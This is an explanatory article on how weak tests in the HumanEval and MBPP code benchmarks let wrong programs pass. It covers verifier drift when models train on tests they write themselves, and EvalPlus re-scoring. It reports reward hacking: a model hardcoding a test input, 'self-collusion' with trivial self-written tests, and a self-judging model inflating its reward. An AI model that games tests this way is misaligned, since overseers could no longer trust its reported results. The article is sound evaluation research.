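# Weak human-written tests in code benchmarks and what they hide about models trained on their own tests

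## Code benchmarks, their tests, and models trained on tests they write

A code benchmark is a set of programming problems with tests, which researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. The model writes a program for each problem, and the program counts as correct if it passes all of that problem's tests. Two popular benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, date from 2021 and consist of problems that can be solved with short Python functions, with a handful of tests for each problem.

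Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training shifts the model toward the attempts that scored well. For code, the score can be whether the program passed its tests. In some recent systems, the model writes those tests itself. Their developers often use benchmarks like MBPP to check whether the training worked.

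### HumanEval and MBPP as designed

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval to measure Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. They wrote its 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to problems from many public sources. Each problem has a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a description that often includes an example or two, a reference solution and tests. Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.7 tests per problem, but Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 9.6, with a median of 7 and a range of 1 to 105, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. That paper introduced EvalPlus, a project that adds automatically generated tests to benchmarks.

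*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) describes MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a benchmark from Google. Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 tasks, each with a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three tests. The tests are assert statements, which compare the function's output with an expected value and raise an error if the two differ. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 3.1 tests per task.

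HumanEval uses hidden tests, which are left out of the prompt, while MBPP's usual prompt includes the asserts that will score the model's program. Austin and colleagues found that their model very occasionally exploited this. For example, one task asks for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on), but only one of its three tests uses a Woodall number, 383. The model wrote a program that checks whether the input is 383.

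A more ordinary failure turned up in Task 11, which asks for a function that removes the first and the last occurrence of a given character from a string. Its tests are:

```python
assert remove_Occ("hello","l") == "heo"
assert remove_Occ("abcda","a") == "bcd"
assert remove_Occ("PHP","P") == "H"
```

In each of these strings the character appears exactly twice, so a program that deletes every occurrence passes as well:

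```python
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    return s.replace(ch, "")
```

Austin and colleagues checked their best model's sampled solutions for this task and found that all of them did this. They added a harder test, in which "hellolloll" should become "helollol", but the one-line program above returns "heoo".

A false pass is a wrong program that passes every test it is run on. To measure how common false passes were, Austin and colleagues wrote deliberately difficult tests for 50 of MBPP's test problems. For 33 of these problems, the model had produced at least one program that passed the original tests, and for 29 it had produced one that also passed the difficult tests. So roughly 12% of the problems counted as solved were not. This estimate rests on four problems and a 2021 model with 80 tries per problem, so it shows that false passes are more than rare accidents but is weak evidence of their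 exact rate.

The opposite error, a false fail, happens when a correct program fails because a test, the reference solution or the time limit is at fault. While hand-checking part of MBPP, Austin and colleagues found tests that compared decimal numbers for exact equality, so a rounding error could make a correct program fail. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, and descriptions so vague that a capable model could reasonably interpret them in a way that doesn't match the tests. Much of the literature calls the two errors false positives and false negatives.

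### From test runs to pass@k

Chen and colleagues scored models on HumanEval by running each program in a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps untrusted code from harming the machine. A program must pass every test to count as correct, so one that passes nine tests out of ten scores zero, the same as one that crashes.

The usual headline number is pass@1, the share of problems that a single sampled program solves. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes. One could measure it by drawing k programs per problem and checking whether any passes, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of programs for each problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and computed

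```
pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, all fail. If 3 programs out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.83 for the same case, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

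The c in this formula counts every program that passes the tests, including incorrect ones. The effect of these false passes on the score depends on k. If a model writes 200 programs for a problem and the only one that passes is incorrect, the problem contributes 0.005 to pass@1 and 0.5 to pass@100. Pass@1 is safer in this respect, and it is still commonly used. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa et al., 2026) reports it for five OpenAI models on HumanEval+, the EvalPlus extension of HumanEval.

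### Training on test results

Reinforcement learning from tests runs in a loop. The model writes several programs for a problem, and each program gets a reward, typically 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make programs like the rewarded ones more likely.

A common algorithm for this is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method it replaced, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO drops the second model and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. For a group of G programs with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of program i is

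```
A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

where std is the standard deviation. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.) A positive advantage makes a program more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

Suppose 2 programs out of 8 pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If one of the two is a false pass, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct program. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, false passes included. (The verifier is whatever decides the reward, in this case the tests.)

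If all 8 programs pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A permissive test, one that nearly every program passes, has this effect even if it isn't wrong, because it carries almost no information.

### Coder, tester and the table between them

Good tests are expensive to write, and several groups have tried having models produce them. There are then two roles. The coder writes solutions and the tester writes tests, and either one model plays both under different prompts or two models take a role each. Running every solution against every test gives a table of passes and fails. Here is a small made-up one for Task 11:

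| Program | "hello", "l" gives "heo" | "abc", "z" gives "abc" | "banana", "a" gives "bnn" | "banana", "a" gives "bnan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes first and last (correct) | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Deletes every occurrence | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Removes the first only | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The "abc" test is permissive. The two "banana" tests contradict each other, and the table doesn't show that "bnan" is the right answer. Choosing the program that passes the most tests results in a tie between the correct program and the one that deletes everything. A rule that also counts how many sampled programs behave the same way will choose the more common of the two, and the model of Austin and colleagues wrote only the wrong one.

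Systems differ in how they get hold of the truth that the table lacks:

- CURE, the system of Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, uses one model for both roles and adds columns for human-written tests. The coder's reward is the number of human tests its program passes. The self-written tests are there for the tester to learn from, so they never decide the coder's reward.
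- Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train two models with opposed rewards, one for passing tests and one for writing tests that the other's code fails. They check each test's expected output against a reference solution and correct it where it is wrong.
- Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, do without human tests and reference solutions in the basic version of their system. A fixed selection rule picks a set of probably correct programs from the table, and a program earns its reward by being in that set.

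ZeroCoder therefore leaves the most room for the reward to go wrong unnoticed.

In the CURE paper, Wang and colleagues also worked out when counting passes is enough to rank a correct program above a wrong one. Let p_u be the share of self-written tests that are right, p_01 the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and p_00 the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. They assume that samples are independent and that a correct program passes every right test and no wrong one. Everything then depends on the sign of

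```
μ = p_u (1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u) p_00
```

Adding tests makes the ranking more reliable when μ is positive, but it makes the wrong program more likely to rank higher when μ is negative. If 80% of tests are right, p_01 is 0.5 and p_00 is 0.1, then μ is 0.38. If p_01 rises to 0.95 and p_00 to 0.3, μ drops to −0.02. Someone who tracked only the share of right tests would miss that the reward now favors wrong code, because the share is still 80%.

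### Verifier drift

These quantities can change during training because the model that writes both the programs and the tests is changing. Verifier drift is the loss, over training, of a reward's ability to separate correct from wrong code. It is an umbrella term with no settled definition, and researchers have mostly named the particular part of it they encountered.

Gupta and Joshi use a quantity, J, that could measure drift. J is 1 minus the share of wrong programs that earn the reward, minus the share of correct programs that don't. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, so drift would show up as a falling J. J is a crude summary because it treats errors as random. Zhang points out that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, so the error never averages out.

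Tests can drift by becoming permissive. Fan and colleagues observe that if a tester is rewarded whenever correct code passes its test, a test as empty as `assert True` earns the full reward. To counter this, they add a reward for catching deliberately broken programs. In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues describe a related danger they call "self-collusion", in which a single model that can see its own code writes trivial tests for it because the reward for passing outweighs the penalty for weak testing.

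The clearest demonstration comes from outside code. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), one model both followed instructions and judged whether it had followed them. Its measured reward rose while its accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. The model could inflate its reward just by answering yes more often as the judge. The analogy to code is suggestive but not exact, because a model that writes tests has to produce tests that run.

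A selection rule can also become miscalibrated without being changed, because training can make its assumptions false, such as the assumption that most tests are reliable. Fan and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy "selector drift". *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports a similar effect in image generators, where a frozen judge's agreement with an outside panel fell as the model being trained moved away from its starting point. Updating the judge on its own labels helped only briefly, and the best agreement after each update fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

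A model that misreads a problem can write a wrong program and a test that expects the same wrong answer, so the program passes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models, favouring faults that few of the benchmarks' own tests exposed, and then had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, and tests written independently of it caught 25%. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also reports that models produce more tests confirming a bug when the prompt contains the buggy code. Withholding the code from the model that writes the tests seems to help, but those tests still missed three quarters of the faults.

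*Coding Triangle* (2025) hints at where the agreement comes from. When a model supplied only the test inputs and reference solutions supplied the expected outputs, the model's programs did up to 5% better than on the true tests. When the model also supplied the expected outputs, its programs did up to 40% better. The comparison is rough because both figures are maxima, but it suggests that wrong expected outputs matter much more than easy inputs. None of these three studies of code used reinforcement learning, so they show that the shared mistakes exist before such training starts, but not whether it makes them more common.

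Task 11 shows why weak tests make a finished model hard to judge. Suppose a model's self-written tests gradually come to treat deleting every occurrence as correct, and the coder learns to do so. The training reward would not reveal the mistake, and neither would the MBPP score, because MBPP's three tests accept the same program. A mistake that those tests catch would have lowered the score. This is a practical concern because Fan and colleagues use MBPP as one of their benchmarks, and its weak tests might not show that the training reward had gone wrong.

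## Working out what a benchmark score can detect

Task 11 is a single problem, but simple arithmetic shows how much false passes can distort a whole benchmark score and when drift in the training reward would be visible in that score.

### Correctness and score

Let a be the share of a model's programs that are correct, and f the share of its wrong programs that pass the benchmark's tests. The model's pass@1 score s is then

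```
s = a + (1 − a) f
```

Let a be the share of programs that are correct, and f the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. If a is 0.60 and f is 0.15, the score is 0.66, and wrong programs contribute 0.06 of it. If more training lowers a to 0.58 and raises f to 0.25, the score rises to 0.685 even though the model writes fewer correct programs. The drop in correctness takes 0.017 off the score, but the extra false passes add 0.042. A rise in f to just over 0.19 would have been enough to hide the drop.

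These values are realistic. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran programs on HumanEval's original tests and then on the extended EvalPlus tests, whose results they treated as correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, they put f at 0.25, and their other figures imply that a was about 0.56.

False fails add another unknown. If a share g of correct programs fail, the score becomes

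```
s = a (1 − g) + (1 − a) f
```

If a is 0.60 and f is 0.15, raising g from 0 to 0.05 lowers the score from 0.66 to 0.63. The calculation should include g because false fails can outnumber false passes among the faults in a set of tests. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on very large numbers.

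The score alone isn't enough to work out *a*, because *f* and *g* are also unknown. Even without false fails, a score of 0.66 could mean that *a* is 0.65 (if *f* is 0.02) or 0.51 (if *f* is 0.30).

### Two measures of false passes

Papers often report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is a different quantity from f. Call it q. To convert one into the other:

```
q = (1 − a) f / s          f = q s / (1 − a)
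```

In the example above, q goes from 9% to 15% while f goes from 15% to 25%. The conversion is useful when a paper gives scores on both weak and strong tests. If a model scores 0.80 on the original tests and 0.72 on tests good enough to stand in for the truth, then q is 10% but f is about 29%. (This assumes that every program passing the strong tests also passes the original ones.)

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model, and kept those that passed the original tests. Of the programs they kept, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often, so q was higher for weaker models. This pattern came largely from tasks with poor tests. More than a tenth of passing programs were wrong on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks they analysed and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks,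 and the pattern was stronger on those tasks.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the same programs but measured f, and found that it rises with a model's ability. On HumanEval, f ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and the ranking of 17 models by f almost matched their ranking by accuracy. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier result, but the two papers measured different things, and both findings can be true. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, these values of f mean that 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's percentage is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests accept a larger share of the wrong ones it does write.

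Stroebl and colleagues were interested in q because it limits resampling, which means generating programs until one passes the tests. For a single problem, with no false fails, Iyengar gives the chance of ending up with a correct program after at most N tries as

```
(a / s) × [ 1 − (1 − s)^N ]
```

As N grows, this approaches a/s, which is 1 − q. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and f is 0.2, then s is 0.44. Five tries raise the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 64%, but no number of tries can raise it above 68%. So if a stronger model gets more than 68% right on its first try, the weaker one can't match it by trying again. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that couldn't match GPT-4o this way. They also found that when a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted.

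### Why a few tests miss rare errors

A test can catch a wrong program only if it uses an input on which the program goes wrong. Suppose a program is wrong on a share ε of inputs, and k tests use independent random inputs. The chance that at least one of them catches the program is 1 − (1 − ε)^k:

| The program is wrong on | 3 tests | 10 tests | 105 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 88% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
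| 5% of inputs | 14% | 40% | 99.5% |
| 1% of inputs | 3% | 10% | 65% |
| 0.1% of inputs | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |

The 3-test column corresponds to MBPP's original tests, and Zhang counts about 105 extra tests per task in the EvalPlus version. If a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, it takes about 3/ε tests to have a 95% chance of catching the error, or about 60 tests when it fails on 5% of inputs. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues point out in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 still has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. They argue that benchmarks should require machine-checked proofs of correctness instead.

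The same formula may explain why f is higher for stronger models. With random tests, f would be the average of (1 − ε)^k over a model's wrong programs, so it depends on which mistakes the model makes. If half of a model's wrong programs are crude (wrong on 50% of inputs) and half are subtle (wrong on 5%), its f with three tests is 0.49. If training removes the crude mistakes and leaves the subtle ones, f rises to 0.86, even though the model has improved and the tests haven't changed. A rising f therefore doesn't prove drift, but a value measured before training may be badly out of date afterwards, and Iyengar recommends measuring f again whenever the model changes.

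Real tests aren't independent random draws, and they can be better or worse at catching errors than random ones. Test writers try to include inputs likely to break a program, so a few of their tests can catch as many errors as a large number of random ones. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 64 programs per competitive programming problem. They ran the programs on various inputs and chose the one whose outputs agreed most often with the others'. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests led to much better choices than 64 random inputs.

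But tests can also be so similar that several detect little more than one would, as with the three for Task 11. One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and its original tests contain only whole numbers. Stroebl and colleagues show a program that passes these tests even though it rounds every number down, turning 2.5 into 2. Adding more tests with whole numbers would not catch the error. Large sets of carefully chosen tests have gaps too. Ma and colleagues describe two programs that passed all of a benchmark's tests for a problem about removing adjacent pairs from a list. On a new list of seven numbers, one returned 159 and the other returned 167 because it ignored the rule that the pairs must be adjacent.

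### Shared blind spots

Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have seen no gap between weak and strong models if they had used the original tests both to select programs and to grade them. The same problem arises in evaluating a trained model when the benchmark's tests miss the same errors as the training tests.

Suppose that, because of a flaw in the reward, a share d of the model's answers change from correct programs to wrong ones that pass the training tests. Let h be the share of those wrong programs that also pass the benchmark. The benchmark score then changes by

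```
−d (1 − h)
```

If d is 5 points and h is 0.2, the score falls by 4 points. If h is 0.9, it falls by half a point, and if h is 1, it doesn't change. The score can also rise without the model writing more correct programs. If the 5 points of answers were already wrong and failed the benchmark, replacing them with the new wrong programs adds 5h points. The benchmark can therefore detect drift only when it catches errors that the training tests miss.

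Keeping h low requires tests that exercise different behaviour, not just different inputs. For example, a fourth test for Task 11 could check that removing the first and last "n" from "noon" gives "oo". It would share no input with MBPP's three tests, but the same wrong program would pass it. So Zhang's finding that the original and extra tests have no inputs in common on 313 of 378 MBPP tasks doesn't establish that h is low.

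Writing more tests from the same understanding of a problem doesn't help much either. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies coding problems that contain a false premise. A model wrote tests for these problems, and the tests were used to select one program out of 64. The study measured how often this selected a wrong program when a correct one was available. Using more than five tests lowered that rate by at most 0.4 points on HumanEval+ and 3.1 points on MBPP, because the additional tests relied on the same false premise. This partly answers the question, left open by Stroebl and colleagues, of how their results would change if models wrote the tests.

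Models that judge answers directly, without running tests, also tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. Tests differ from judges, but shared mistakes are probably a problem for them too, so a benchmark is a better check on self-written tests if its own tests come from another source. Human-written tests do, although three of them may still miss the same unusual inputs that the model missed.

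A benchmark also shows drift only after the drift has affected the model's programs. If the self-written tests become so permissive that learning stops, the benchmark score levels off instead of falling, which can also happen for many other reasons, such as the model reaching the limit of its ability.

### Sampling error

Even a change that the tests could detect may be too small to distinguish from chance. If a model scores 80% on HumanEval's 164 problems, with one program per problem, the standard error is

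```
√( 0.8 × 0.2 / 164 ) = 0.031
```

or about 3 points, which makes the 95% interval roughly 74% to 86%. For the difference between two such scores, treated as independent, the standard error is 4.4 points, so the gap must reach almost 9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 2.5-point rise in the earlier example would be nowhere near significant.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error in a benchmark score. Prediction noise arises because a model writes a different program each time it tries a problem. Data noise arises because the benchmark includes only some of the problems it could have. Averaging over repeated samples reduces prediction noise, but reducing the data noise in a single score requires more problems.

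When comparing two models, pairing helps with data noise. It means comparing the models problem by problem, so that the difficulty of the problems, which affects both, largely cancels out. Wang gives these typical figures for two models that score around 50% on HumanEval:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one sample per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
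| Unpaired, averaged over many samples | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one sample per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many samples | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

A paired comparison counts only the problems on which the models' results differ. Suppose a model solves 10 problems after training that it failed before, and fails 6 that it used to solve. Its score rises by 4 problems out of 164, or 2.4 points. The standard error is about √(10 + 6)/164, which is also 2.4 points, so a rise of this size could easily be chance. With pairing and many samples per problem, a 4-point fall from drift would be detectable, but a half-point fall would not.

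Training also adds randomness. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds produce different models, so a single run per method can't show whether the method or luck made the difference. Running several seeds helps, but every run faces the same problems, so the spread between runs leaves out data noise. Wang makes the same criticism of training curves, which plot a model's score on one fixed benchmark as training proceeds. Because every point on the curve uses the same problems, a curve that stays above another throughout training can be weaker evidence than it looks.

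With enough runs, the measured difference between two training methods can be fairly precise. Zhang trained small models on MBPP with two different rewards, using five seeds for each. The 90% interval for the difference in scores on held-out problems was −0.42 to +0.74 points.

More seeds, samples and problems make the estimate of s more precise, but they don't reduce f, because false passes don't average out. In the earlier example, a large enough experiment would confirm that the score had risen from 0.66 to 0.685, even though the model was writing worse code.

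## Re-scoring programs with many more tests

The most direct way to lower f, the share of wrong programs that pass, is to run the same programs on more tests. This requires no new problems, and it doesn't require the model if someone saved its programs. EvalPlus made this practical for HumanEval in 2023 and later for MBPP.

Liu and colleagues begin with a program that ChatGPT wrote for HumanEval's problem 58, which asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. In essence, the program was:

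```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first two lines do everything the problem asks. The last line turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list, and because Python sets don't keep an order, this can undo the sorting. The program still passed all of HumanEval's tests. Here are two of them, followed by one of EvalPlus's:

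| Input lists | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

Whether a test catches this bug depends on the size of the numbers. Standard Python stores a small set in a table with eight slots and puts the whole number n in slot n mod 8 if that slot is free. The numbers 0 to 7 therefore come out in order, while 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first, so a hundred more tests with numbers below 8 would also have missed the bug. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of open code models, attributes the miss to the original inputs being too short, but the third test's output is no longer than the second's.

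### How EvalPlus makes its tests

A test needs an input and an expected output. EvalPlus generates inputs automatically and gets the outputs by running a reference solution. For each HumanEval problem, Liu and colleagues did the following:

1. **Seed inputs.** They showed ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing test inputs, and asked for new ones. The instructions, which EvalPlus (2023) lists in slides for the paper, asked for difficult, complex or corner-case inputs. Three prompts gave about 30 inputs per problem. A language model can meet requirements that defeat most random generators, such as that a string must be a palindrome, but it is too slow and expensive to write thousands of inputs.
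2. **Type-aware mutation.** A program then picked inputs at random and changed them slightly, in a way that depends on the type of data. A number goes up or down by 1, a string loses or repeats a piece, and a list loses, repeats or gains an item. The program could also reuse values from elsewhere in the inputs. Each new input joined the pool and could itself be mutated, with a target of 1,000 new inputs per problem and a budget of one hour.
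3. **Input contracts.** Mutation can produce inputs that the problem never meant to allow, such as a negative length, and a program isn't wrong for failing on those. For 83 of the 164 problems, the team wrote contracts by hand, which are conditions such as `assert n > 0`, and discarded every input that broke one.
4. **Comparison.** Each model-written program runs on the remaining inputs, and its outputs must match those of the reference solution. The match must be exact, except for a small tolerance on decimal numbers. The program must also finish each test within 0.2 seconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer.

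One pair of lists in problem 58 is [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4]. Adding 8 to the second list is enough to expose an error in ChatGPT's program, which then returns [8, 2, 3, 4].

The result was HumanEval+, which has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in the original HumanEval. Four simple problems with more than 100 random tests each raise the original average, which is 7.3 without them. In HumanEval+, half of the problems have more than 980 tests, but one has only 12.

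### The 2023 results

Liu and colleagues scored 26 models on both sets of tests. The table shows eight of them, each scored on one program per problem. The last two columns follow from the scores if we treat the programs that pass HumanEval+ as the correct ones.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Share of passing programs that are wrong (q) | Share of wrong programs that pass (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
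| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% | 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 12% | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 6% | 13% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 18% | 16% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 14% | 7% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 19% | 8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 11.6% | 11.0% | 5% | 1% |

The paper reports relative falls of up to 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. These figures correspond to q, not to percentage points. Of the eight models, GPT-4 lost the most percentage points, and about half of its incorrect programs had passed the original tests.

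Similar models' scores fell by different amounts, which is more worrying for anyone comparing two versions of a model. Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama are both built on CodeLlama 34B, and WizardCoder led by less than two points on the original tests. The extra tests rejected 14 of WizardCoder's passing programs and 7 of Phind's, which put Phind ahead.

The paper's best-known finding is that two open models, WizardCoder and Phind, overtook ChatGPT on HumanEval+ after doing no better than it on HumanEval. The extra tests clearly lowered all three models' scores, but the evidence that they changed the ranking is thin. WizardCoder leads ChatGPT by 2 problems out of 164 and Phind leads it by 6, both within sampling error. When the paper samples 200 programs per problem, the order is the same on both sets of tests. Phind scores 71.6% on HumanEval and 67.0% on HumanEval+, ChatGPT scores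 69.4% and 62.5%, and WizardCoder scores 61.6% and 54.5%.

### Cutting 764 tests to 16

To save time, Liu and colleagues also looked for a small set of tests that would catch nearly as much as the full set. They listed what the full set achieves, then repeatedly added the test that covered the most of what was still missing. This is a standard approximate method for the "set cover" problem.

They tried three lists. The first contained the branches of the reference solution that the tests run, meaning the different ways its if-statements and loops can go. The second contained mutants, which are copies of the reference solution with one small deliberate bug, such as `<` changed to `<=`. The third contained wrong programs written by other models. (They left out the programs of the model they were scoring, since a new model's mistakes aren't known in advance.) The table gives the number of GPT-4's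 and ChatGPT's passing programs that each set of tests rejected, worked out from the published scores:

| Tests chosen to preserve | Average tests, including the original ones | GPT-4 programs rejected | ChatGPT programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches run | 11.3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mutants caught | 11.4 | 9 | 6 |
| Other models' wrong programs caught | 13.8 | 16 | 13 |
| All three | 16.1 | 17 | 13 |
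| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 20 | 16 |

Tests chosen to run the same branches as the full set caught only a fifth of GPT-4's false passes, and tests chosen to catch the same mutants caught fewer than half. Choosing tests by which real wrong programs they caught worked much better, because models tend to make the same mistakes. This is also a reason not to use the small set on a model trained on its own tests, since such training might produce mistakes that no model from 2023 made and that the 16 tests were not chosen to catch. The small set also saves little time, 23% or slightly more according to EvalPlus, because the full evaluation normally stops at a program's first failure.

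### Faulty reference solutions

The method depends on correct reference solutions, and some of HumanEval's were defective. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and compared the new versions with the originals on the generated inputs. They found 18 defects in the originals: 10 solutions had faulty logic, 5 mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and 3 were too slow.

Problem 124, for example, asks whether a date is valid. For the months with 30 days, the original solution rejects a date if

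```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so this condition is true whenever the day is above 30, whatever the month, and the solution rejects 31 December. None of the original tests revealed the mistake, and it did little harm as long as nobody used the solution to produce expected outputs. If EvalPlus had generated tests from it, every correct program would have failed on 12-31-1999. An error in the reference solution causes false fails in tests generated from it, and a larger set of inputs is more likely to trigger the error.

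HumanEval+ had errors that the team corrected later. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists fixes to the contracts, inputs or reference solutions of more than a dozen problems.

### MBPP+ and its shrinking task list

MBPP needed more repair. EvalPlus started from MBPP's own hand-checked subset of about 427 of the 974 tasks. According to Ecosyste.ms, the first version of MBPP+ kept 399 tasks after dropping ill-formed ones, corrected wrong reference solutions, and raised the average number of tests per task from 3.1 to 108.5.

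In April 2024, EvalPlus removed another 21 of its 399 MBPP tasks, mostly because MBPP's own tests for them were wrong. EvalPlus warned users to expect pass@1 to rise by about 4 points on both the original and the extra tests. Deleting impossible tasks could by itself explain a rise of that size. A model that passed 279 of the 399 tasks scored 69.9%. If it failed all 21 of the deleted tasks, it now passes 279 of 378, or 73.8%.

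A trained model's new MBPP+ score can therefore look 4 points better than an older published baseline even if the model hasn't improved. Version numbers are not much help, because version 0.2.0 of the software came with 399 tasks and version 0.2.0 of the dataset has 378. The number of tasks is a safer guide. For example, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* used 399 and Zhang used 378.

### Re-scoring saved programs

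To re-score a model, one needs a file with each saved program on its own line, next to the name of its task:

```
{"task_id": "HumanEval/58", "solution": "def common(l1, l2): ..."}
```

Two commands then clean up the programs and run them:

```
evalplus.sanitize --samples samples.jsonl
evalplus.evaluate --dataset humaneval --samples samples-sanitized.jsonl --test-details
```

The first removes any explanation that the model wrote around its code, which would otherwise stop the program from running. The second should run inside a sandbox such as Docker. It prints a "Base" score for the original tests and a "Base + Extra" score for both sets together. In EvalPlus's example, GPT-4 gets 0.884 and 0.768, and the second figure is one problem higher than in the 2023 paper. The option `--test-details` runs every program on every test instead of stopping at the first failure, which helps later in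 working out why a program failed. Even with 200 programs for each HumanEval problem, the run takes about 2 to 10 minutes on a machine that can run 64 processes at once.

To check a model trained on its own tests, researchers can compare programs saved before and after training, scored with the same version of EvalPlus. If the extra tests caught nearly all the false passes, this comparison would reveal a fall in correctness that the original tests hid, such as the 2-point fall in the earlier example. On HumanEval, though, a fall that small is barely detectable even in a paired comparison with many samples.

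Several details of the set-up can change the result:

- **Which tests count.** The official HumanEval+ and MBPP+ scores require a program to pass the original and the extra tests. Some papers use the extra tests alone and still write "MBPP+". Zhang, who did this deliberately and says so, found that 1.4% of the programs that earned a reward on the extra tests failed the original ones. Re-scoring two of his three model families by the official rule lowered their pass rates by 0.2 to 0.9 points.
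- **Time limits.** A correct program fails if it runs out of time, which can happen because the machine is slow or busy. The minimum limit per test has also grown over the years, from 0.05 seconds to 0.2, then 0.5, and 1 second in EvalPlus's later instructions. The same program can fail under one version and pass under another.
- **The Python version.** EvalPlus moved its Docker image to Python 3.10 because older versions rejected correct programs that used newer syntax.
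- **Cached results.** EvalPlus saves its verdicts in a file next to the programs. Anyone who changes the tests or the time limit has to delete that file or force a new run, or the old verdicts will come back.

EvalPlus also publishes the programs it collected from many models, so a user can check a new set-up by first reproducing a known score.

### When the extra tests are wrong

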